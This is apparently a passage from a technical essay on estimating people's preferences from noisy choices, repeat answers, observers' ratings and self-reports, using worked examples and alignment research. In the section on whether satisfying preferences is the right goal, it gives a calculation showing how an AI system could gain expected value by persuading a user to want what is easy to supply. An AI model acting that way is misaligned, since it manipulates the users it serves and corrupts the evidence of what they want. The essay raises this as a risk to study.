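(1 − 2q)² = 2a − 1

The agreement a therefore gives the error rate, q = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2, and the minimum factor by which to multiply the number of anchors, 1/(2a − 1).

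*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides recent data on such agreement. In that study, 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past. The chatbot had used stored personal information for only one answer in each pair. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last two columns apply the formulas above.

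| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Error rate | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 0.15 | at least 2.1 times as many |
| One answer slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.29 | at least 5.8 times as many |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 0.20 | at least 2.8 times as many |

Ten people are far too few to estimate these numbers precisely. The 95% interval for agreement on strong preferences is about 60% to 84%, so the factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5. For slight preferences, the interval is 41% to 74%, which includes 50%, the level at which answers carry no information and no number of anchors is enough. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has a margin of error of 22 points. These calculations treat all 75 judgments as independent, but each person judged several pairs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

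The five-point response scale also complicates the calculation because its middle option was "about the same". Someone who moved from a preference to a tie neither repeated their choice nor reversed it. If 4 of the 12 changes among the strong preferences were moves to a tie, excluding them would leave agreement on 34 of 42 pairs, or 81%, and the factor would fall to 1.6.

The employer would have similar trouble estimating q for Ana. Suppose she answers 40 questions twice and gives the same answer both times to 30 of them. The formula gives an error rate of 0.15, with a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.26. This uncertainty hardly matters if she accepts 45% of offers, because the corrected share stays between 0.40 and 0.44. If she accepts 71%, the corrected share could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.94. So the employer should repeat questions mainly when her acceptance rate, overall or for some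 kind of offer, is far from one half.

The formula underestimates Ana's error rate if she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, because this makes agreement too high. It also underestimates her error rate if that rate varies between offers. For example, if she errs 5% of the time on half the offers and 35% of the time on the rest, her average error rate is 0.20, but the formula gives 0.16. Two answers per offer are also not enough to determine the direction of her errors, because they yield only her acceptance rate and her agreement, and these two numbers can't determine the true share and two separate error rates. Three answers per offer would be enough in principle.

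### Error or a change of mind

The formula also assumes that Ana wants the same things on both occasions. If her father falls ill between the two answers, they may differ and both be correct. The formula would count the difference as random error and overestimate q.

Medical researchers have studied such changes because doctors may rely on wishes that a patient recorded years earlier. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. In the 15 good-quality studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment.

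Murali and colleagues conclude that these preferences are highly dynamic. But random error would produce a similar pattern in patients whose preferences never changed, because every extra question is another chance for an error. With an error rate of 0.15 on a yes-or-no question, 26% of such patients would appear to change their minds over two assessments, 48% over four and 68% over seven. This rise of about 8 points per assessment is close to what the review found.

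Other findings in the review do suggest real changes of mind. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, and in another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to switch to preferring quality of life over a longer life. Random errors would not depend on a recent hospital stay or hopelessness. But if preferences drifted steadily, longer studies should have found more change, and the good-quality studies showed no relationship between length and change. There were only 15 of these studies, so the review could easily have missed a relationship.

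An earlier review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim found more stability. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, it concluded that most patients' preferences stay the same but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. If random error in two yes-or-no answers caused all of these changes, the error rate would be 0.18 per answer, and estimating the patients' preferences would take at least 2.5 times as many answers as it would without error.

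Stability also varies with the question. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six goals up to three times over 24 weeks. Ratings were stable for 61% of participants on extending life and for 80% to 86% on each of the other five goals, such as being comfortable. If these were yes-or-no answers with independent errors, the error rate would be about 0.15 for extending life and 0.05 to 0.07 for the rest. An error rate that the employer estimates from choices about Saturday shifts may likewise be wrong for choices about promotions.

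High agreement can be misleading when it covers only people who gave the popular answer. Physician's Weekly summarises a study that asked older Americans in 2012 and again in 2018 whether they would accept life-prolonging treatment if they were dying. Among those who would refuse it, agreement was 86% if they were in severe pain and 92% if they were severely disabled. Suppose that 90% of people want to refuse and everyone has an error rate of 0.10. Of the people who refuse the first time, 89% will refuse again, but only 50% of those who accept the first time will accept again, because half of them had accepted by mistake. The formula should use overall agreement, which is 82%. Using 89% would give an error rate of 0.06 instead of 0.10.

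Asking the same questions three times can help separate random error from changes in preference. If Ana's preferences are stable and her errors independent, her first and third answers should agree as often as her first and second. If her preferences are drifting, the first and third should agree less often. To estimate q, the employer should repeat questions after a few days or weeks, when Ana has probably forgotten her answers but her circumstances are likely to be the same. If her preferences do change, the employer needs new anchors, because correcting for random error does not update the old ones.

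### When errors depend on how much the target cares

A constant error rate is unrealistic because people seldom slip when one option is much better for them than the other. The *logit choice model* allows for this. Let u_i be Ana's utility from accepting offer i minus her utility from refusing it. The probability that she accepts is

P(accept i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ u_i))

where θ measures her consistency. If θ is zero, she answers at random. As θ grows, she chooses the better option more and more reliably. For a choice between two offers, u_i becomes the difference in utility between them, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula with θ added. Reward models such as the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* simply set θ to 1.

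If θu_i is 0.5, Ana prefers to accept but refuses 38% of the time. If it is 2, she refuses 12% of the time, and if it is 4, less than 2%. Most of her errors are therefore on offers she hardly cares about, where a wrong prediction does little harm.

Ana's choices reveal only the product of her consistency θ and the utility difference u_i. A utility difference of 2 with a consistency of 1 gives an acceptance probability of 0.88, and so does a difference of 0.5 with a consistency of 4. She may therefore want the offer very much and answer carelessly, or want it only a little and answer carefully. Asking her again only improves the estimate of the 0.88. We can learn how often she errs on an offer, but not how much utility she loses when she does.

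This matters if the employer wants to send whoever would enjoy Oslo most. If one employee has a product of 2 and another a product of 1, the first may want the posting more or may be more consistent. To compare them, the employer must assume they are equally consistent or collect other evidence, such as how much pay each would give up. The same problem arises when comparing kinds of offer for one person. The formula converts the retest's agreement rates to products of about 1.7 for strong preferences and 0.9 for slight ones, so strong preferences are about twice as strong as slight ones only if people were equally consistent on both.

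Trade-offs within one person's choices don't have this problem. In the earlier example, Ana's weights were −2 for company and 1 for each extra thousand euros a month, so she would need an extra 2,000 euros a month to work in a group. Doubling θ doubles both estimated weights and leaves this amount unchanged. The employer can therefore learn the amount from her choices, as long as her consistency is the same for all the choices it compares.

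### Correcting quick answers with careful ones

The employer can ask Ana to reconsider some of her answers instead of estimating an error rate. Suppose she gives quick answers about 80 randomly chosen offers. For 20 of these, also chosen at random, she then reads the full contract and answers again a few days later. The employer treats the careful answers as her true preferences.

Many organisations check labels this way, with ordinary coders labelling a sample and an expert deciding some of the cases. Chew and Williams (2026) developed an estimator for this design, called *partially adjudicated design-based supervised learning*, in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Design-based supervised learning resembles the prediction-powered estimate and weights each label by its known probability of selection. Chew and Williams nest one such correction inside another.

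Let g_i be a prediction of Ana's careful answer from the colleagues' ratings and the features of the offer. Let g′_i be a second prediction that also uses her quick answer, and A_i the careful answer itself. When every offer has the same chance of selection at each stage, the estimate is

corrected average = (mean of g_i over the 2,000 offers) + (mean of g′_i − g_i over the 80) + (mean of A_i − g′_i over the 20)

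The last term, the inner correction, uses the careful answers to measure how far the second prediction is off. The middle term, the outer correction, uses the quick answers to correct the prediction for the whole list. If the three terms are 0.42, 0.03 and −0.05, they add up to 0.40, so Ana wants to accept 40% of the offers.

Errors in the quick answers make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as the careful answers are right and the employer knows every probability of selection. This holds for any kind of error, even one that Ana makes every time or shares with all her colleagues. The employer should use cross-fitting to fit the two predictions.

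Chew and Williams tested the method by estimating a regression coefficient, whose true value was 1, from simulated data with 50,000 items. Two coders labelled about 5,000 of the items, and an expert labelled 10% or 25% of those. Compared with using only the expert's labels, the method reduced the typical error by 17% in the easiest of three scenarios, by 10% in the middle one, and by essentially nothing in the hardest, which had unreliable coders and few expert labels. On about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, it reduced the error by 15%, although the labels treated as true came from a separate panel of crowdworkers.

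The gains are modest because most of the information about errors still comes from the expert. The quick labels help most when careful labels are scarce and the quick ones contain information the ratings lack.

A simpler procedure, treating the coders' majority vote as the truth, made the estimated coefficient far too small, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value in any of the three scenarios. Some items were hard for both coders, so their shared errors remained in the majority vote. The estimated overall share of positive items was within 0.01 of the truth, although its intervals were still too narrow. This pattern fits the formula for yes-or-no errors. Because the true share was 0.43, close to one half, errors in the two directions nearly cancelled in the overall share, but they still shrank the differences between items.

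In the simulations, leaving out the last term and trusting the second prediction gave much narrower intervals, but they contained the true value only 65% of the time in the easiest scenario and 7% in the hardest.

Some of the 80 offers can have a higher chance than others of being selected for Ana's careful answers. Chew and Williams found somewhat larger gains when the expert mostly checked items on which the two coders had disagreed. The employer could similarly favour offers for which Ana's quick answer contradicts her colleagues' ratings, provided it weights the answers accordingly. Every other offer still needs some chance of selection, as with the anchors.

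With only 20 careful answers, the second prediction has to be very simple. It could be just two numbers, the share of quick yeses that Ana confirmed and the share of quick noes that she reversed. The simulations had at least 500 expert labels, so we can't infer from their gains how much a sample this small would help.

The method also depends heavily on the careful answers being correct. When Chew and Williams made the expert wrong on 5% of items, and more often on items with high values of the variable they were studying, the coefficient came out 0.13 too low and the intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. Ana's careful answer will be wrong if she is mistaken about what living in Oslo would be like, and more thought will not correct it.

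### Several noisy labels and no true one

If nobody can supply careful answers, the employer may still be able to estimate error rates from several unreliable ones. Suppose two sources of yes-or-no labels have error rates q_1 and q_2 and err independently. Their agreement, a_12, then satisfies

2a_12 − 1 = (1 − 2q_1)(1 − 2q_2)

The test-retest formula is the special case in which the two error rates are equal. When they differ, one equation cannot determine both, but a third source adds two more equations, and together they give

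(1 − 2q_1)² = (2a_12 − 1)(2a_13 − 1) / (2a_23 − 1)

Suppose the three sources are Ana's own answers, her sister's predictions and the majority view of her colleagues. Ana agrees with her sister on 67.5% of offers and with her colleagues on 64%, while her sister and her colleagues agree on 60%. The right-hand side is 0.35 × 0.28 / 0.20 = 0.49, so Ana's error rate is 0.15. This calculation doesn't require knowing which of her answers were wrong.

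Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, develops a more general version for texts labelled by two or more coders, which allows error rates to differ between true labels. With only two coders, another variable, such as the party of a politician whose speeches they are classifying, can replace the third source. The method assumes that the coders err independently given the true label, that nothing else in the text affects their answers, and that each coder is right more than half the time.

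The independence assumption fails if the target and the observers make the same errors. Suppose Ana and her colleagues answer from short descriptions, some of which omit weekend work, while her sister has read the contracts. Ana's error rate is still 0.15 and her colleagues' is still 0.30, but they are now wrong together on 9.5% of offers instead of the 4.5% expected under independence. Their agreement rises from 64% to 74%. The formula then gives 0.35 × 0.48 / 0.20 = 0.84, which corresponds to an error rate of 0.04 for Ana. The employer would wrongly conclude that she hardly ever errs, and could not detect the mistake from the three sets of answers.

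The basic anchor correction does not remove such an error either. If the missing information makes Ana and her colleagues overvalue an offer by the same amount, the gap between her answer and their rating does not change, so averaging more gaps would not help.

Nakamura suggests testing the independence assumption on about 100 texts that the researcher has carefully labelled. Within each true category, the test shuffles the labels to see how strongly the coders' errors would be related by chance. It has little power to detect whether other features of the text affect the labels, because texts differ in many ways. Nakamura expects most violations to come from vague instructions, which coders interpret in their own way. For Ana, this is a reason to specify the pay, hours and length of every offer. He also warns that independence may be hard to achieve with language models because their training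 data overlap. The correlated errors that Kohli and others measured support this.

The evidence for this approach comes from simulations, in which using several noisy labels gave less bias than treating one as the truth. Nakamura analysed real speeches about immigration with a version of the method that assumes perfect labels, even though the coders' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The test needs true labels, so to run it on Ana's answers, the employer would first have to collect the careful answers that the method is supposed to replace. With those, the employer could use partial adjudication, which does not require independent errors.

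## When the target's choices are systematically mistaken

A systematic mistake is one that Ana makes every time, so repeating the question doesn't reveal it. Suppose she accepts every Saturday shift her manager offers in person and regrets each one the next day. Her answers are consistent but a poor guide to what she prefers.

### What the correction removes

Write m_i for the target's systematic mistake on option i, so that the target's choices reflect t_i + m_i instead of t_i. (This m_i is unrelated to m_ij, which stood for an observer's belief in the mixture equation.) Leaving aside individual biases and random errors, the observers' mean rating is still t_i + c_i. The gap between rating and choice is then

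(t_i + c_i) − (t_i + m_i) = c_i − m_i

and subtracting this gap from the rating gives

(t_i + c_i) − (c_i − m_i) = t_i + m_i

So the correction removes the observers' bias and adds the target's mistake. If the observers knew about the mistake and allowed for it, the correction discards that knowledge.

Ana's colleague Ben smokes and has told everyone that he wants to stop. His friends consider 200 occasions on which he might light a cigarette, such as after lunch or while waiting for a train, and estimate the probability that he would really want to on each. Their mean rating is 0.15. Suppose the true mean is 0.10, because he would still like an occasional cigarette at weddings. Ben then records what he does on 50 of these occasions, drawn at random, and he smokes on 40 of them. If his friends' mean rating for those 50 was also 0.15, their estimated bias is 0.15 − 0.80 = −0.65, and the corrected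 estimate is 0.80. The correction has increased the error from 0.05 to 0.70. Recording more occasions would only narrow the interval around 0.80.

The corrected average is therefore a better estimate of preferences than the raw one only if the target's average mistake is smaller than the observers' average bias. Subtracting only a fraction k of the gap leaves an error of (1 − k)c + km, which can be zero if c and m have opposite signs. For example, Ana's colleagues may overrate her willingness by 0.10, while she turns down some offers out of shyness, making her acceptance rate 0.07 too low. The gap is 0.17, as before, and subtracting 59% of it would give her true preference of 0.50. But the employer sees only the total gap and can't tell from it how much comes from each error.

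A gap of zero also doesn't prove that the choices are sound. If Ben's friends had predicted what he would do instead of what he wants, they would have said 0.80, and their ratings would have matched his choices exactly.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

The figure of 0.10 for Ben's true preference was an assumption. Other explanations fit the same data:

| Explanation | Ben's preference | Friends' bias | Ben's mistake |
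|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to stop but gives in to cravings | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| He would like to smoke about half as much | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| He wants to smoke, and his friends disapprove | 0.80 | −0.65 | 0 |

In every row, the preference t_i and the friends' bias c_i add up to 0.15, and t_i and Ben's mistake m_i add up to 0.80. Ratings alone could not separate t_i from c_i. Anchors seemed to separate them only because the correction assumed that m_i was zero.

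In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is very general. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* R gives every action in every situation a value to that person between −1 and 1. The *planner* p contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases, and turns a reward function into a *policy*, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy.

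The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Ben may care about nothing and smoke by reflex. Or he may have wanted every cigarette he smoked and none that he turned down, with a planner that always picks the most rewarding action. Or he may have hated every cigarette he smoked and wanted every one he turned down, with a planner that always picks the least rewarding action. These explanations predict his behaviour exactly as well as his friends' explanation that he wants to be healthy but gives in to cravings.

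Watching Ben for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. Ben says he wants to stop, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because talking is behaviour too, and someone who loves smoking might say this to please his friends. Acting on the wrong explanation can have serious consequences. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier result by Everitt and others to show that a helper who knows only the person's behaviour cannot rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible outcome.

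### Why simplicity does not help

These rival explanations look absurd, but we can't reject them the way scientists usually reject absurd explanations, by preferring simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so a description of the two can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. "Ben wants whatever he does" needs only a description of what he does and a few lines of code. His friends' explanation also has to specify how strong each craving is and when he gives in to it.

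We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. Given any explanation that fits, we can reverse both the reward function and the planner, so that the planner now seeks what it used to avoid. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs.

The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the right explanation takes a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases involve a lot of detail, which a full explanation would have to include. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for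 wine. But even if the conjecture is false, the problem of the reversed reward function remains.

In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong consider other measures of simplicity. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the absurd explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the ones above but should still allow combinations of them.

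Another appendix shows how evidence about the way someone reaches a decision could help. Alice is playing poker with Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she stays in the game. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when the chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in when the chance is low. This works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled with what they compute.

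### Using people's judgements of one another

Choosing among explanations that fit equally well requires a *normative assumption* about which behaviour expresses a preference and which is an error. This assumption cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Treating Ben's choices as the truth about his preferences is one such assumption, and treating his cigarettes as lapses is another.

People constantly make these assumptions when they judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share normative assumptions which they did not learn from observation, and propose identifying these assumptions and using them to infer preferences. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, makes the stronger claim that a person's preferences are an interpretation people instinctively apply to one another, rather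 than a fact about the world. A machine without this instinct could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks this conclusion would not be wrong.

Others think there is a fact to discover about what a person prefers. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) treats a person's values as psychological facts and cites neuroscience research that explains motivation by the brain's calculations of expected value. If this view is right, Ben's behaviour still doesn't reveal his preference, but other evidence might.

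Anchoring assumes that m_i is zero, so it attributes the whole of Ben's gap of −0.65 to his friends. Armstrong's approach instead uses shared judgements, including those of Ben's friends, to help define what Ben wants. If shared judgements define what he wants, c_i is zero wherever people agree, and the same gap means that the share of occasions on which Ben smokes is 65 percentage points higher than he wants.

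### When everyone is wrong together

This may be reasonable for Ben, but it could be disastrous for Ana. Suppose none of the twelve colleagues knows that her father is ill, so they all agree that she would be happy in Oslo and is just afraid of change. If their agreement defines her preferences, her refusal counts as a mistake. Entire professions have made worse errors of this kind. The American Psychiatric Association, for example, classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973.

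Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that such judgements vary. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. An account of Ben's biases would therefore partly reflect the background of whoever wrote it.

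One reply is to use only people's general views about what causes errors, not their verdicts on particular people. Most people would accept that someone who misread the contract or had only ten seconds to decide may have chosen wrongly, without believing that anyone who turns down Oslo must be confused.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers a principle that could replace a list of such views. Under *resource rationality*, people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, and their errors result from those limits. This makes it very unlikely that Ben hates every cigarette he smokes, since a lack of time or attention would not lead him to pick the worst option every time. Mindermann and Armstrong had already considered this idea. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly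 the same as evolution's. It is also unclear whether addiction results from limited attention.

Another reply is to choose the judges more carefully. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss people who help train AI systems by labeling text as harmful or harmless. If most of these labelers are insensitive to some form of discrimination, following the majority will build that insensitivity into the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people the harm would affect most. Ana's employer could similarly ask people who have cared for a sick parent whether refusing Oslo looks like a mistake.

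If the employer ignores observers' shared judgements and accepts every choice as it stands, the effects of addiction and pressure from managers count as preferences. But agreement alone doesn't justify overruling a choice, because observers who share a prejudice can agree just as strongly as observers who share knowledge. It would be safer to overrule a choice only when the observers can name a cause, such as a misread contract, that the target would also accept as a reason to choose again.

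### Anchoring only on considered choices

The employer could limit the anchors to choices that Ana makes with full information and enough time. This assumes that her mistakes come from ignorance or haste. Resource rationality supports this restriction because it gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation.

The employer should still draw the offers at random, then give Ana the contract for each one and a week to consider it. Past decisions that she thought about for a long time can't replace these answers, because people tend to think longest about offers they are unsure of. If she doesn't have time for that many careful answers, the employer can use the two-stage design of Chew and Williams.

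Better information corrects only some mistakes. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes only because they falsely believe smoking is nearly harmless, and asks whether an AI should help that person smoke. If this smoker had accurate information, their choice would reveal what they prefer. But Ben already knows the risks, so telling him again would change nothing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some changes in preferences have nothing to do with information. People can come to want only what is available to them, adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or choose a new way of life. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so looking for the informed preference does not show which should count.

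### Comparing choices with self-reports

One can use choices and self-reports as two separate sets of anchors, without deciding in advance which to trust. Suppose Ben also reports each evening how much he had wanted to smoke on the recorded occasions, and his mean answer is 0.12. Correcting his friends' ratings with his choices gives 0.80, and correcting them with his self-reports gives 0.12. The difference of 0.68 is the mistake in his choices minus the mistake in his self-reports. Ben gives up nothing when he reports a preference, so his self-reports can be wrong too, as hypothetical choices can.

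The difference may have a pattern. Suppose it is 0.86 on the half of the occasions when people around Ben were smoking and 0.50 on the other half. Being around smokers then affects his choices more than his self-reports, which is useful to know if he wants help quitting. But the pattern doesn't prove whether his choices or his self-reports are mistaken, since he may be more embarrassed to admit that he enjoys smoking with others.

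This approach trusts choices and self-reports where they agree, which assumes that they do not share a mistake. Adding a third kind of evidence, such as how the person feels the next morning, would still require an assumption. Each new source adds an equation but also an unknown, its own possible mistake, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations.

### Trusting different people about different things

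Simine Vazire's *self-other knowledge asymmetry* model predicts when people judge their own traits more accurately than others do. The prediction depends on how easily others can observe the trait and how *evaluative* it is, meaning how desirable or undesirable people consider it. People should be better judges of their own hard-to-see traits, such as anxiety, and others should be better judges of highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence.

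Vazire (2010) tested the model in *Who Knows What About a Person?* by having 165 people rate their own personality and collecting ratings of each person from four friends and up to four strangers. Laboratory tests separately measured what the participants were like. Vazire explains in *Knowing Others and Being Known* that researchers can test intelligence with an IQ test, observe dominance by counting interruptions in a group discussion, and provoke anxiety by asking someone to talk for two minutes about what they like and dislike about their own body.

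Overall, self-ratings were no more accurate than ratings by friends and family. They were more accurate for traits like anxiety, equally accurate for visible traits like talkativeness, and less accurate for traits like intelligence and attractiveness. Self-ratings of intelligence and attractiveness had almost no relationship to the test results because some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so vanity was not the main reason they were less accurate. Friends and family often gave higher ratings than people gave themselves, but they gave the highest ratings to those who were more intelligent or attractive.

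The choice of observers also matters. In a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire added that strangers and even friends have trouble judging traits that are both hidden and evaluative, such as insecurity. People very close to someone are probably the best judges of these traits.

The pattern is less clear for specific abilities. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 448 Austrian pupils on six abilities and compared the results with the pupils' own estimates and those of two classmates each:

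| Ability | Who judged it accurately at 14 | Who judged it accurately at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Pupils and classmates | Pupils and classmates |
| Creative | Pupils and classmates | Pupils and classmates |
| Verbal | Classmates | Classmates, and to some extent pupils |
| Spatial | Nobody | Pupils |
| Managing others' emotions | Pupils | Pupils, and to a small extent classmates |
| Managing one's own emotions | Pupils | Pupils |

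Neubauer and colleagues predicted that classmates would judge pupils' creativity better than the pupils themselves did, as in Vazire's study, and that the same would be true of spatial ability. Both predictions were wrong. The two emotional tests were not very reliable, so those rows are less certain.

The employer, following the model, would trust Ana about whether travelling makes her anxious, and her colleagues about whether she is as happy to share credit as she claims. The employer would then use her answers to correct her colleagues' ratings for the first kind of question but not for the second. This assumes that what holds for traits also holds for preferences. Nobody has shown this, and it would be hard to test, because there is no equivalent of an IQ test for what someone wants.

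Some disagreements disappear when the employer asks a more precise question. Vazire gives the example of a woman who calls herself shy although her friends disagree. She may be thinking of how nervous she feels in company, while they are thinking of how much she talks, and both can be right. Likewise, Ben's friends may be describing his plans for his life, while his shopping habits reflect his cravings at noon.

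### Which choices should count

Economists face the same problem when they use choices to judge what makes people better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule under which, roughly, option x is better than option y for someone if that person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim explains in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that the rule is meant to avoid assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

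If Ana always chooses her home town over Oslo, no matter who asks or how they phrase the question, Bernheim and Rangel's rule says home is better for her. But if she accepts Saturday shifts when her manager asks in person and refuses them by email, the rule ranks neither working nor resting above the other. Under weak assumptions, the rule never ranks options in a cycle, with x better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

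The drawbacks are that the rule leaves many options unranked and counts a persistent mistake as a preference. If Ben smoked at every opportunity, the rule would rank smoking as better for him, but if he sometimes throws the packet away in the morning, it would leave smoking and not smoking unranked.

Random errors also make the rule harder to apply. If Ana prefers home but errs 15% of the time, the chance that she picks it in ten separate choices in a row is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Anyone applying the rule to real answers therefore has to allow for some errors, for example by ignoring an option she picks less than a quarter of the time.

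Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their rule often can't rank options, but note that it can be refined in principled ways, for instance by excluding choices people make under pressure. If the employer excludes the shifts Ana accepted face to face, only her refusals by email remain, and resting ranks above working. Treating the emails as better evidence is again a normative assumption, but an explicit one that Ana can dispute.

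### Reporting a range

If no single assumption seems safe, the employer can report the results under several. For Ben, the range would run from 0.12, based on his self-reports, to 0.80, based on his choices. For Ana, suppose the employer believes that pressure raises her acceptance rate by at most 0.10 and that nothing lowers it. Her corrected average of 0.43 then becomes a range from 0.33 to 0.43. Adding the sampling margin of 0.12 at both ends widens the range to 0.21–0.55.

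More anchors can narrow the sampling margin but not the 0.10 in the middle, which comes from the assumed limit on Ana's mistakes. An employer that would make the same plans anywhere in the range doesn't have to decide which assumption is right. If its plans would differ, the disagreement is about what counts as a mistake, and asking her more questions of the same kind won't resolve it.

### Whether satisfying preferences is the right goal

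The methods so far assume that the target has a preference and that the only difficulty is finding it. In their critique of how researchers try to align AI systems with people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that sometimes no complete preference exists. Someone choosing between political freedom in one country and material security in another may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. Forcing an answer would produce an anchor but no reliable information about t_i.

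*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, and that it is unclear which should have authority. It also notes that an AI system can influence the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. If we measure only whether people get what they say they want, we can't tell whether the system has respected their wishes or changed them.

Mindermann and Armstrong show why a system might do this even if it thinks the new wishes are probably not genuine. Suppose that meeting Ana's present wishes is worth 10 units. The system could instead persuade her to want night shifts, which are easy to supply. That would be worth 100 units if the new wish were genuine and 9 if it were not. With only a 2% chance that the wish is genuine, the expected value of persuading her is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 9 = 10.82, so the system would do it. Any anchors that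 the employer collected afterwards would confirm that she wants night shifts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected should agree on. In their account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, does not manipulate that person's values, and leaves hard choices open instead of pretending to know the best option. Such an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, so it needs the same kind of evidence, but it would use that evidence differently. Based on a corrected rating, it might tell Ana about the Oslo post and explain the job, but it would not accept or refuse for her.

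## Testing corrected predictions against real choices

Before the employer relies on corrected ratings, it should check that they predict choices the correction hasn't used. Suppose Ana has answered questions about a hundred randomly drawn offers. The employer sets 30 of the answers aside at random and estimates the colleagues' bias from the other 70. It then predicts the 30 answers from the corrected ratings and compares the predictions with what she said.

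### Comparing with simpler predictions

A common score for such predictions is the mean squared error, the average of (prediction − choice)² over the held-back offers. When the employer predicts 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 if Ana accepts and 0.64 if she refuses.

The score means little unless the employer also scores simpler predictions on the same 30 offers. The table shows the rough scores to expect with the figures used so far, assuming the colleagues' own wishes are only weakly related to Ana's.

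| Prediction for each offer | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| What the colleagues would choose for themselves | 0.32 |
| Ana's acceptance rate on the 70 anchors | 0.25 |
| The colleagues' own wishes, calibrated on the 70 anchors | 0.23 |
| Raw ratings | 0.19 |
| Ratings minus one constant | 0.16 |
| Ratings minus a separate bias for social and solitary offers | 0.13 |

If the corrected ratings did no better than the raw ones, the correction would be pointless. If they did no better than Ana's overall acceptance rate, the ratings would not help tell offers apart. If they only matched the colleagues' calibrated wishes, the colleagues would have added nothing beyond their own tastes. The employer has to calibrate those wishes on the same 70 anchors, because otherwise the ratings could do better just because they were corrected.

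Ana's indecision alone accounts for about 0.115, so a score of 0.13 is close to the best possible.

Thirty answers make a weak test, however, because the expected improvement of 0.06 from the raw ratings to the last row has a margin of about 0.07. The employer could easily fail to confirm a correction that works. *Cross-validation* splits all hundred answers into groups, as in cross-fitting, so that the employer can score a prediction for every anchor. This reduces the margin to about 0.04.

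If the employer tries ten versions of the correction and keeps the one with the best score, that score will overstate how well that version works, because it probably won partly by luck. The employer should instead compare the versions by cross-validation on 70 anchors and use the other 30 only once, to test the version it keeps.

Holding back answers is less useful if the employer only wants the share of offers Ana would accept. The average of 30 yes-or-no answers has a margin of error of 0.18, so the test could detect only a large error. The random draw is a better safeguard. Either way, the employer should re-estimate the bias from all hundred answers after the test.

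### Errors by kind of offer

The employer should check social and solitary offers separately, since a constant correction leaves errors of about 0.19 in opposite directions for the two kinds. With 15 held-back offers of each kind, the employer can estimate each error to within a margin of 0.18, which is only just enough to detect it.

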